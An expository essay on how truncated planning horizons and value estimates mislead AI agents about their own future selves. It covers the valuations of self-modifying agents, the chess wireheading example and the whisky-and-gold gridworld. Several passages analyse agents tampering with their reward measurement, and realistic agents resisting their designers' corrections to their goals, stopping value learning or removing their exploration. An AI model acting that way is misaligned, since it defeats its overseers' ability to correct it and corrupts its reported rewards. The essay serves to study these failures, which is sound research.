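# What bounded lookahead hides about an agent's own future preferences

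## Where an agent's later self enters its plans

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Some agents only react, while others plan by predicting where several courses of action would lead and starting on the one with the best prediction. Predictions can't continue forever, so a planning agent looks only a limited number of steps ahead, which is called truncation, and either ignores what follows or estimates it. The agent will still be acting after that point, so any estimate of what follows includes an assumption about how it will act. Usually the assumption is that the agent will still want what it wants now and do what it would do now.

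Truncating an agent's lookahead is harmless for most actions, but it can cause problems when an action changes the agent's dispositions, meaning whatever determines how it will act later. These include its goals, its rule for choosing, how often it acts at random, and how far ahead it looks. A self-corrupting action changes the agent's dispositions so that it then does worse by the goals it had before the change. Truncation can make an action that changes dispositions look better or worse than it is, and simple arithmetic is enough to produce both errors.

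### A driver with three junctions in view

A driver on a long trip home has a habit for every situation, such as slowing down in rain or keeping to the motorway unless it is jammed. A complete set of such habits is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. The reward is a number that scores each step, here the minutes spent, counted as negative. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of how machines learn from reward, defines the agent's aim as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The value of a situation is the sum the agent can expect from there on under a particular policy, so the same junction has a higher value for a good driver than for a bad one.

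An agent often gives later rewards less weight by multiplying each one by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps 0.84. One can read 1 − γ as a guess at the probability that everything ends at the next step. At γ = 0, the agent is myopic and cares only about the immediate reward.

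To compare routes, the driver needs a world model, which is a way of predicting what follows from each turn. The driver's model is a map plus some knowledge of evening traffic, while a machine's is often a neural network trained on past experience. The planning horizon, H, is the number of future steps considered explicitly, so a driver who works out the next three junctions in detail has a horizon of three. Poole and Mackworth's textbook section *Planning Horizon* gives the example of a doctor who has time for one test before treating a patient, and so plans over two stages. Discounting and a horizon both reduce the influence of future rewards, but discounting shrinks them gradually without removing them, while a horizon excludes every reward beyond it, however large.

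The driver plans three junctions ahead and relies on experience for the rest of the trip, which usually takes two hours from the bridge. Using a learned estimate of future value in place of unexamined steps is called bootstrapping. At the next junction, the driver checks the map again and works out the next three junctions, which is called replanning. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the machine version, receding-horizon control, as a four-step cycle. The controller estimates the current state, solves the planning problem over a fixed window, applies only the first planned action, then takes new measurements, shifts the window and repeats.

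Now the driver comes to a service area and considers driving past without resting. That would save fifteen minutes, but the driver would be drowsier for the last hour, and neither the map nor the remembered two hours reflects that.

### The standard score of a plan

Planners of this kind usually give a plan of H steps the score

r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + … + γ^(H−1)·r(H) + γ^H·V(s)

Here r(1) to r(H) are the rewards that the world model predicts for the steps in the window, s is the situation it predicts at the end of the window, and V(s), the tail estimate, is the estimated value of that situation. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), a paper on model-based control, gives the formula with an unspecified final reward as the last term. *TD-MPC2* (2023) presents a controller that learns its own world model and uses a learned value function as the last term. To find a good plan, the controller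 draws many candidate sequences of actions, runs each through the world model, scores them and concentrates the next draw around the best ones. Some planners omit the tail estimate. For example, *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) maximises only the reward inside the window.

There are good engineering reasons for having a tail. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* points out that without one, planning is a local method that misses anything more than H steps away. A longer window would help, but a learned model's small errors compound as it predicts further ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that TD-MPC2 avoids this problem by using a tail estimate. Windows therefore stay short. For example, in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) use a default of three steps in a controller for simulated humanoids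 and other high-dimensional bodies.

If an agent earns the same reward at every step forever, the tail's share of the score is γ^H, or about 97 percent when γ = 0.99 and H = 3. An assumption about the later agent that is built into the tail therefore affects almost the whole score.

### Four assumptions in one formula

No symbol in the formula stands for the agent's later self, which nevertheless comes into it in four places.

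The formula scores the actions inside the window together, as though the agent were committing to all of them now. But a replanning agent carries out only the first action. Its later selves choose the rest, each using a new plan whose window extends further into the future. An agent is naive if it assumes that its later selves will follow the original plan, and sophisticated if it predicts that they may not and accounts for this when planning.

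An agent that plans naively can be too pessimistic. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, going up from the start leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one, a second move up earns 30 and a move down earns nothing; in the other, the payoffs are reversed. An agent that fixes both moves in advance expects only 15 from going up, so it goes down, which always earns 20. An agent that expects its later self to check which state it is in before making the second move goes up and earns 30 every time.

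The driver can also make the opposite error, planning to rest at the next service area and then, on reaching it, putting off the rest until the one after. An agent's choices are time-inconsistent when it abandons an earlier plan without having learned anything new. An agent that keeps replanning over a fixed window can postpone a task forever.

The tail estimate also depends on which policy is assumed to act after the window ends. In TD-MPC2 that policy is the actor, a fast neural network that suggests actions to the planner. The planner improves on these suggestions and chooses the actions the agent takes. So V(s) estimates what would follow if the actor took over at the end of the window, which it never does. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, call this policy mismatch. They let the actor run for 100 episodes and compared its real returns with the predicted ones. The predictions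 were 15 percent too high for a simple hopping robot that had to stand, 231 percent too high for a trotting dog, and 746 and 2159 percent too high on two humanoid tasks.

The paper's explanation is that the planner collects the training data. The robot seldom goes where the actor alone would have taken it, so errors about those places are never corrected. In a small example from the paper, a planner that starts on the left of a map always finds the best ending and never visits a second ending whose value it overrates. When it starts on the right, the uncorrected value leads it to the worse ending. Nothing in these tasks damages the robot, so the figures don't measure self-corruption. But they show how wrong a tail estimate can be about behaviour that is rare in the data, and an agent that has never been impaired has no data at all on what it earns once impaired.

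Boyalakuntla and colleagues lower the estimate of the return beyond the lookahead horizon wherever several value networks disagree about it. This and two other changes raised the average return on a hard balancing task from 98 to 387, though with a spread of 255 between runs. A penalty like this would catch an action that corrupts the agent itself only if the damage showed in the state the networks receive.

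A change in the agent itself often would not show in its plans. Murphy distinguishes three simultaneous processes in a learning agent: the states of the environment, the agent's internal states, which hold its beliefs, and the parameters of its policy, which a learning algorithm keeps adjusting. The formula projects only the situation s. If s includes the agent's own condition, as it might include the charge of a robot's battery, a plan can include damage to the agent and the tail estimate can assign it a value. If s has no such variable, the formula treats two futures that differ only in what has become of the agent as the same. The driver's map, for example, shows roads and junctions but not the driver's drowsiness.

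In Murphy's general scheme, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its state with an internal goal. If an action changes that goal, the agent could judge later outcomes either by the goal it has while planning or by the goal it will have by then. At eight in the evening the driver wants to be home by midnight, but by eleven the driver is exhausted and may want only to pull over and sleep, and be quite content to do so. Formal work on agents that rewrite themselves separates three kinds of valuation. Realistic valuation applies the agent's present goals to what its changed self will really do. Ignorant valuation also applies its present goals, but assumes the agent will keep following its present policy. Hedonistic valuation uses whatever goals the agent has at each moment.

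### Outside the world or inside it

Whether a world model can include the agent's own condition depends on whether the theory behind it places the agent inside or outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of what is missing from the theory of real-world agents, illustrate the choice with two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller, and nothing in the game can change his brain. He can treat himself as an unchanging atom and need not ask whether he will be different later. Emmy plays real life and is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, so whatever can happen to them can happen to her. She can improve herself, but in doing so she can spoil her original goals.

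Agents like Alexei are dualistic, and agents like Emmy are embedded. The standard dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal, which weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Its defining belief, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) state it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, is that its policy is fixed and no event in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI can still learn, because its actions adapt to what it observes, but it cannot represent an event that replaces the rule by which it responds. At most, such an agent could model the damage as part of the environment, as a situation where its actions stop having their usual effect. A longer horizon would not fix this, since a dualistic driver could plan every turn of the route home and still predict being wide awake for the last one.

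For an embedded agent, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, the future self is just another part of the environment. To plan for the long term, the agent therefore needs a model of how it will act later and some trust in its later goals and reasoning. The model need not be complete. Someone about to visit a new city, for example, plans the driving route and leaves the details to their later self.

Others have formalized the idea. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give an agent a model of its environment that includes beliefs about its own future actions. They argue that an agent which has to check, repair or upgrade itself needs to be aware of its own functioning. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further. Their agents jointly predict their observations and their own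 actions, and each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe that contains the agent and its way of learning. The paper mainly studies how such agents deal with others that resemble them, but their hypotheses can also include the event that AIXI leaves out.

An agent that reasons about its own actions can run into problems. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill and decides by looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it can prove that it will take the five, then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true in formal logic, because its first half is false. The agent may find a proof of this statement first and take the five because of it. Wyeth and Hutter found a different problem in a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same universal rules as everything else. In a world where each observation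 repeats the action just taken, its predictions never settle on that rule for some sequences of actions. They add that the agent might never produce those sequences, so it is unclear how well it would do in practice.

The controllers described above are in the same category as Alexei. Their world models predict the robot's state and its rewards, and the actor keeps the same weights throughout the imagined future. Training changes those weights between plans, but a plan's score doesn't account for that change.

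### Twenty steps, worked through

In this example, which uses invented numbers and no discounting, an agent runs for 20 steps. At step 1 it can take an action that gains it 5 immediately but impairs it, so that it loses 1 at each step from step 3 onwards. With 18 such steps, the action is worth 5 − 18 = −13, so the agent should not take it.

A plan with a horizon of H steps, where H is at least 2, includes the gain but only H − 2 of the costs, so the action's estimated value is 5 − (H − 2). With a horizon of four steps, the estimate is +3. It is positive for every H below 7, zero at 7, and negative from 8 on.

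| Steps examined (H) | Gain 5 now, lose 1 per step from step 3 | Pay 5 now, gain 1 per step from step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +5 | −5 |
| 4 | +3 | −3 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −3 | +3 |
| 20 (whole life) | −13 | +13 |

Adding a tail estimate does not repair the short plan if both options receive the same estimate. Suppose the unimpaired agent earns 2 per step, and the tail estimate comes from its experience in that condition. With H = 4, sixteen steps remain, and the estimate for them is 32. Not taking the action scores 8 + 32 = 40, and taking it scores 8 + 5 − 2 + 32 = 43. The difference is still +3, but the true totals are 40 without the action and 27 with it.

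The tail estimate of 32 is correct for the agent that declined but 16 too high for the agent that accepted, and only this difference in error causes the wrong choice. Adding 1,000 to the correct estimates for both would not change the choice, which is one reason a controller with badly inflated values can still work. A short window also does no harm if the tail estimate accounts for the impairment. An impaired agent earns 1 per step, so the correct tail for the agent that accepted is 16, and the four-step plan's total is 11 + 16 = 27, the true figure. The estimate can account for the impairment only if the state at the end of the window contains some sign of it.

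Replanning does not help either. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that planning afresh at every step reduces the harm done by plans that ignore new information, and this is true when a later step can correct an earlier one. Here the first step determines the outcome. By step 3 the agent observes its losses but has no action left that would stop them.

Discounting can also change whether the action is a mistake. With γ = 0.9, the eighteen losses total 6.9 at the moment of choice, and the action is still a mistake, worth −1.9. With γ = 0.8, they total only 3.1, and the action is worth +1.9. An agent that discounts this steeply makes no error by accepting. Its plan includes the losses, but they are too small after discounting to outweigh the gain, so the action is not self-corrupting by the agent's present goals. An agent that doesn't discount can make the same choice because its truncated plan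 leaves out too many of the losses. It would reject the action if its plan reached far enough.

The right-hand column reverses the signs. The agent immediately loses 5 points by tampering with the device that measures its reward, and from step 3 on the device credits it with 1 unearned point per step. If the agent plans over all 20 steps, it values tampering at +13 and does it, but if it plans over only four, it values tampering at −3 and refuses. The short window that let the agent ruin itself in the first version prevents tampering here because it cuts off most of the later gains. The +13 assumes that the agent values the extra points. If its present goals concern what the device was supposed to measure, those points are worth nothing to it, so tampering is worth −5 and the agent refuses even when it plans over all 20 steps.

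### How large the loss can get

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, a study of agents built on language models, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the worst-case loss from truncated planning. Their planner adds up the rewards of the next k steps and counts everything later as zero. If a task has T steps and a single step can bring a reward of at most R, there are environments in which the planner earns at least R × ⌊(T − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ less than the best policy, where the brackets mean rounding down. The loss thus grows with the ratio of task length to k. In a task of 20 steps, it is at least 9R for k = 1, 3R for k = 4, and R for k = 9.

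The proof uses a chain of identical segments. At the start of each, the agent chooses between a good branch and a decoy. Neither branch gives any reward for k steps, and on the next step the good branch gives a reward of R. Both branches therefore total zero within the lookahead window, so the agent follows a fixed tie-breaking preference for the decoy and loses R in every segment.

This environment is built to defeat the planner, with each reward exactly one step beyond the planner's window. A tail estimate that recognised the good branch would remove the loss altogether. The environment also leaves the agent itself unchanged. Both branches lead to the start of the next segment, where a planner with a longer window could begin to choose well. An agent that has impaired itself gets no such fresh start. In the 20-step illustration, one choice leaves it worse off on every step from the third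 to the last.

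## Agents that can rewrite their own goals: three ways to value the change

The agent in the 20-step illustration could harm itself in only one way, but an agent that can edit its own program has many ways to do so and could even give itself a different goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently intelligent system would normally avoid changing its goal, because its later versions are more likely to achieve the goal if they still have it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) illustrates the argument with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The machine should choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which is to keep its goal.

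Omohundro made his argument without mathematics. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned it into theorems and found that it holds for only one of three ways of valuing the future.

### Actions with two parts

In their model, the agent acts and observes in an endless cycle, and its policy picks each action based on the whole history so far. A utility function gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up these numbers, discounted by γ. The sum covers infinitely many steps but can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the total for a utility of 1 at every step.

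Each action has two parts. One part affects the world, as a chess move does. The other specifies the policy the agent will use from the next step on, and an agent that wants to stay as it is chooses its current policy. In a variant of the model, the second part specifies a utility function instead, and the agent's next policy is the best one according to that function.

The actions contain names of policies because they can't contain the policies themselves. Policies choose among actions, so there are more possible policies than actions, and there can't be a separate action for each policy. Computer programs are a natural choice of names.

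The model lets the agent install anything that has a name, at any step. This deliberately exaggerates a real agent's abilities, so that a proof that the agent won't modify itself also covers less powerful agents. Everitt and colleagues give more realistic cases, such as a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, or a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Another is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a single rule still determines the agent's actions from its history.

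### The three formulas

Let h′ be the history after the agent has taken an action and the environment has responded. The agent's utility function and policy are u and π before the action, and u′ and π′ after it. E is the average over the responses the agent thinks possible, and V(h′; π) is the value of continuing from h′ under the policy π.

| Valuation | Value of an action | Utility function used | Policy assumed to act next |
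|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u′(h′) + γ·V(h′; π)] | the new one | the present one |
| Ignorant | E[u(h′) + γ·V(h′; π)] | the present one | the present one |
| Realistic | E[u(h′) + γ·V(h′; π′)] | the present one | the new one |

The formulas are recursive, since V is the value of the next action by the same formula. The ignorant and realistic agents use u at every later step, even if they will have replaced it by then, while the hedonistic agent switches to the new utility function with each replacement. As written, the hedonistic formula also assumes that the present policy will keep choosing the actions, but Everitt and colleagues note that their result about the hedonistic agent would still hold if the formula used π′ instead.

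An agent's performance here means the utility that its original utility function assigns to the future that actually happens, in which each action comes from the policy the agent has installed by then.

### A chess player that can set its own score

The paper's running example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves such as "Knight F3". Its utility is the reward it last received, which depends on whether its move was legal and on whether it or its opponent has just won. Because of a bug, the text interface also accepts commands that change the agent's utility function, including one that would make the function always return 1.

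To compare how the three valuations treat this command, suppose that γ is 0.9 and that competent play earns an average of 0.5 per step. Competent play forever is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose that its careless play earns only 0.1 per step by the original function. The agent can send the command together with one last good move, so its play gets worse only from the next step.

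| Valuation | Keep the goal | Set utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command. Theorem 14 in the paper shows that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to install the constant utility function at every step, whatever else it does. No utility can exceed 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, and this policy reaches that maximum regardless of the chess moves. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and people could find it hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down, and the paper leaves open what would decide between these outcomes.

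The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. It predicts that its competent policy will go on choosing the moves, even though the command would replace that policy. Theorem 15 shows that two policies have equal ignorant value if they differ only in which successor they install at one step. Both calculations use the same policy to choose all later actions, and the agent's beliefs, utility function and policies don't depend on past modifications, so the choice of successor doesn't affect the value. The agent therefore has no motive to damage itself or to avoid doing so, and if it breaks the tie the wrong way, its later performance can be arbitrarily bad.

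The realistic agent refuses because it values the change at 1.4. That is 0.5 for the last good move plus 0.9 for a future of careless play, which is worth 1 in total before the one-step discount. By Theorem 16, if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic valuation, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function.

The proof is by induction over time steps. Suppose the current policy acts optimally and could install a successor that would respond badly to some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so the bad response lowers the successor's expected value. Installing the original policy instead would do better after that observation and no worse after any other. An optimal policy therefore picks only successors that also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

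The theorem still allows a realistic agent to modify itself in some ways, for example by installing code that runs faster and chooses equally well. Everitt and colleagues see this as an advantage over adding a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, since a penalty that spared the useful changes would be hard to design.

The theorem also doesn't rule out the tampering in the earlier illustration, where a realistic chess agent hacks the chess program so that it reports wins the agent hasn't earned. The agent's utility is the reward it receives, and the hack raises that reward without changing the utility function.

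### Why searching deeper doesn't help the ignorant agent

The ignorant agent in the chess example adds up value over an infinite future, so its mistake doesn't come from truncation. It values the command at 5 when it is worth 1.4, which makes the self-damaging action look as good as the harmless one. The two would also tie with a horizon of two steps or two thousand, because each further step repeats the false assumption that the agent still follows the competent policy. In the 20-step illustration, a longer plan was enough to correct the mistake because the world model predicted the losses.

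A realistic agent can still choose badly if its horizon is too short. If the realistic chess agent plans only one step ahead and uses no tail estimate, keeping the goal and sending the command both score 0.5, because the damage has not begun. With two steps, keeping the goal scores 0.95 and sending the command scores 0.59, so the agent doesn't send it. Two steps are enough only because the careless play starts immediately. If the new utility function led to the same moves for the first ten steps and to bad ones afterwards, the agent would need a horizon of at least eleven steps.

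Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could have a world model that correctly predicts what its modifications do and still be ignorant, if it doesn't use those predictions to value its actions. More typically, ignorant agents come from dualistic designs. In practice, Q-learning, a widely used learning algorithm, also values actions as an ignorant agent does.

### Hibbard's earlier proof

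Hibbard (2012) had already proved one version of Omohundro's claim in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Hibbard's agent also chooses an action and a successor together, and Proposition 4 shows that it will always choose itself as the successor. The proof is by contradiction. If another successor had a strictly higher value, then after at least one observation it would have to make a better choice than the agent would. But the agent, by definition, always makes the best choice available.

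Hibbard assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would make the effort to change itself for no gain. Everitt and colleagues reply that Hibbard's proof then establishes only that one optimal policy leaves itself alone, while other policies of equal value might not. They add that the same is true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees every self-modification as a tie, so a rule against changing without a strict gain would keep it from ever changing. Their Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

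Proposition 4 also implies that the agent won't alter its own discounting. It doesn't prevent the agent from improving its predictions, which Hibbard treats separately. No planner can assess a better world model by looking ahead, because it would be using its old model to do so. It has to check which model fits what has already happened.

### What Theorem 16 requires

The first policy has to be exactly optimal under the realistic valuation over an infinite future. If an agent is only nearly optimal, its later versions can get steadily worse.

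The agent also has to know what each modification would do. In the model it always knows, because its action names the successor, but a rover that has never hit a rock knows much less. The theorem doesn't yet cover an agent that finds out what a change does by making it. Everitt and colleagues list the next step for the theory as agents that must learn the effects of self-modification.

The agent's beliefs and utilities must not depend on its modifications, so nothing in the environment can respond to those changes. Real environments often contain others who would respond. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that might want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then deal with it differently. In a variant of the paperclip example, a more powerful machine kidnaps the paperclip maker and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation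 as its goal. In such cases an agent could judge the future entirely by its present goals, predict its changed self correctly, and conclude that it should change.

The guarantee covers only the histories that actually occur, so an installed policy may behave badly in situations the agent will never reach. The theorem also does not cover changes from outside, such as a designer resetting the agent's goals.

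### The cost of a stable goal

The last omission matters because the realistic agent protects whatever utility function it started with. If its designers made a mistake in that function and try to correct it, the agent will resist, because a future self with different goals would do worse by its current ones. The chess agent refuses to set its score to 1 for the same reason.

Some agents learn their goals by adjusting their utility function as they gather evidence about what people want. A realistic agent of this kind will want to modify itself to stop this learning, because after each adjustment its later self will pursue something other than its present utility function.

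Self-modification also puts exploration at risk. Agents that always take the action that seems best can get stuck with a wrong world model, so designers often make them act at random now and then. Random actions usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent has a reason to remove the randomness. It judges this using its present beliefs, which the exploration was supposed to correct.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

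Theorem 16 assumes an agent that judges the future by its present utility function. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality alone requires this. They are criticising part of the instrumental convergence thesis of Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals will share certain intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and keeping their goals.

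The objection distinguishes means-rationality, taking suitable means to the ends one has, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. But Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because the failure comes only after the agent has given up the goal.

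Southan discussed the paper with readers in the LessWrong thread *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*. One example there is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a friend's cake on Tuesday. Refusing it fails her old goal, but she no longer has that goal. Southan claims only that means-rationality doesn't forbid dropping a goal. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and doesn't predict that AI systems will drop theirs.

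The natural reply is that Ronya makes her mistake on Monday. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure now that it will later lack the means to its goal. They make an exception when the means is having the goal itself, because as long as an agent still has a goal, it can't have failed at that goal by abandoning it.

A critic in the thread answers with a simplified version of another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. When she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall but is choosing something that will prevent one. The critic holds that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, even before the failure happens, and that keeping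 the goal is one of those means. The critic's argument seems stronger. If Marian threw away her only paintbrush on the first day, she would be irrational that day, even though the wall could not yet have been finished. Southan and colleagues say that the goal differs from the brush because nobody will hold the goal when the failure comes. But that difference matters only if means-rationality is about failures at the time they occur, which is the point in dispute.

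Another reader suggested that the paper was describing the hedonistic agent of Theorem 14. Southan disagreed because a hedonistic agent gains by changing its goal, whereas dropping a goal doesn't dissatisfy anything but need not satisfy anything either. When the reader proposed counting how often Ronya refuses cake, Southan answered that she has no failures either way, because a refusal after she has dropped the goal isn't a failure by her goal.

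That amounts to a fourth valuation, in which the agent's present goal applies to the future only while the agent still has it. The result depends on whether we count failures or successes. Ronya's two options tie if we count failures, but if we count successes, the chess agent gets 5 for keeping its goal and only 0.5, from its last good move, for dropping it. An agent that maximises a sum of successes would therefore keep its goal even under this rule. Southan responds to objections of this type by saying that the argument is only about what instrumental rationality requires, not about any specific utility function.

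Some of the disagreement is over what a goal is. One reader objected that a goal without a desire behind it isn't a goal in the usual sense. A mechanism that picks whatever the system expects to achieve its goal will also reject a decision to abandon that goal. Southan defines a goal only as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and agreed that this issue needs more work.

A commenter in the thread drew a distinction close to the three formulas. Some agents add up future outcomes using the values they start with, and others add up each outcome using the values they hold when it occurs. The commenter expects developers to build the first kind, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it rests on assumptions about how AI systems will turn out, while the convergence thesis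 was meant to hold for any superintelligence, however alien. So Theorem 16 is compatible with the timing problem. The theorem describes agents that judge the future by their present goals, and the timing problem concerns whether every rational agent must do so.

An agent may tend to preserve its goals even where nothing requires it to. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to show that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires, even if those desires are chosen at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds, in discussing self-preservation, that an agent may have several final goals, and what serves one of them may not serve the whole set. The same complication applies to preserving goals.

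Two readers of Southan's post thought that the timing problem applies only to myopic agents. Southan replied that myopia has no bearing on the argument. One of the readers added that the myopia would have to be extreme, since an agent that plans even two steps ahead has a reason to keep its goal, as the chess figures also show. The same reader described an exception, in which an agent wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and its best two-step plan is to get materials and then make the paperclips. If killing wouldn't yield more paperclips at the second step, the agent can drop the ban on killing during the first step and still do exactly what it would have done. Over a longer future, dropping the ban is harmless only if killing never becomes a way to make more paperclips, and an agent that plans only two steps ahead can't tell whether it will.

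## Whisky and gold: value estimates that assume an unimpaired later self

Q-learning values actions as an ignorant agent does. It has no world model and makes no plans. Instead, it learns from experience to estimate the value of each action in each situation, and any false assumption about the later self is built into those estimates. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built an environment where such estimates lead an agent to get drunk.

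The paper presents a set of small grid worlds, each designed to expose one safety problem. In the whisky and gold world, an agent walks towards a gold coin, which earns it 50 points and ends the episode. The agent loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. A flask of whisky stands in the way, and walking over it earns the agent 5 points. Drinking the whisky also raises the agent's exploration rate from 0.2 to 0.9. This rate is how often the agent acts at random instead of taking the action it rates highest.

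The reward is exactly what the designers want, so the agent has no faulty goal to exploit. Drinking is a self-corrupting action because a drunk agent takes much longer to reach the gold and earns less by its own present goal. The state the agent observes includes whether it has drunk, but Q-learning still gets the value wrong.

### Two update rules

Q-learning and a similar algorithm called Sarsa both store an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step, the agent moves this estimate part of the way towards a target. The target combines the reward r it has just received with its estimate for the next situation, s′:

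Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Both targets use one real step and bootstrap everything after it, but they assume different later selves. The maximum in Q-learning's target assumes a later self that always takes the action with the highest estimate. A drunk agent's best action is still to walk straight to the gold, so Q-learning values being drunk as if the agent would do that, although a drunk agent acts at random nine times out of ten. Sarsa's target uses the action the agent actually takes next, random or not, so over many updates its estimates come close to realistic values for a drunk agent's behavior.

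Sarsa is an on-policy algorithm, meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following, whereas Q-learning is off-policy and learns the value of the best policy while following a noisier one.

### The error in numbers

A simplified corridor shows the size of the error. The agent can only step forwards or backwards, the gold is 10 cells beyond the whisky, and there is no wall behind the agent. It can drink the whisky or pass it. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and steps carry no penalty.

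Half of all random actions happen to go forwards. A sober agent therefore steps forwards with probability p = 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and a drunk one with probability p = 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. Let q = 1 − p be the probability of stepping backwards, and let φ (phi) be the average discount the agent incurs in getting one cell closer to the gold. With probability p it succeeds on the first step, for a factor of γ. With probability q it slips back a cell and then has two cells to gain, for a factor of γφ². So φ = γp + γqφ², and the solution that lies between 0 and 1 is

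φ = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2qγ)

The gold is 10 cells away, so it is worth 50·φ¹⁰. An agent that never slips has φ = γ, and Q-learning assumes this in both cases.

| | φ | Value of the gold | Total, with any whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking, as Q-learning values it | 0.990 | 45.2 | 50.2 |
| Abstaining, as Q-learning values it | 0.990 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| Drinking, true value | 0.929 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
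| Abstaining, true value | 0.988 | 44.1 | 44.1 |

Q-learning overvalues drinking by about 21 points and abstaining by about 1. It values drinking exactly 5 points above abstaining however far away the gold is, because it assigns the same future value to the drunk and the sober agent. Drinking actually leaves the agent about 15 points worse off. A sober agent needs 12.5 steps on average to cover the ten cells and a drunk one needs 100, so the real environment's penalty of 1 point per step would make the loss larger.

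Drinking the whisky is sometimes the right choice. If the gold were only one cell away, drinking would be worth 51.4 and abstaining 49.4. Q-learning would choose correctly in that case, but only because a drunk agent would have so little distance left to cover.

### What the trained agents did

Leike and colleagues tested both rules with Rainbow, an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate Q. They trained it for 1 million steps with each of 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs to reduce variance. Rainbow drank the whisky and earned less reward with the Q-learning update, but learned to walk around the flask with the Sarsa update.

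The standard version of Rainbow uses n-step returns, which add up the rewards from n real steps before bootstrapping the rest. Leike and colleagues set n to 1 because an agent with n = 3 quickly learned to avoid the whisky. They wanted a purely off-policy algorithm, and a longer return makes Q-learning partly on-policy because the n − 1 actions after the one being valued are those the agent actually took, including the random ones.

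The same change reverses the choice in the corridor:

| Real steps before the estimate takes over | Drinking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 45.2 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 43.9 | 44.5 |
| The whole episode | 28.9 | 44.1 |

With three steps of lookahead, the agent abstains by a margin of only 0.6 and still overvalues drinking by about 15 points. It looks ahead through two drunken steps after the whisky, then assumes it will walk soberly from where those steps end. It repeats this assumption each time it bootstraps, so every estimate along the way includes a little of the real drunkenness.

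More steps help here because they record what the agent did. A search that assumed the best action at every future step would still value drinking at 50.2, however far ahead it looked. For the same reason, searching deeper didn't help the ignorant chess agent.

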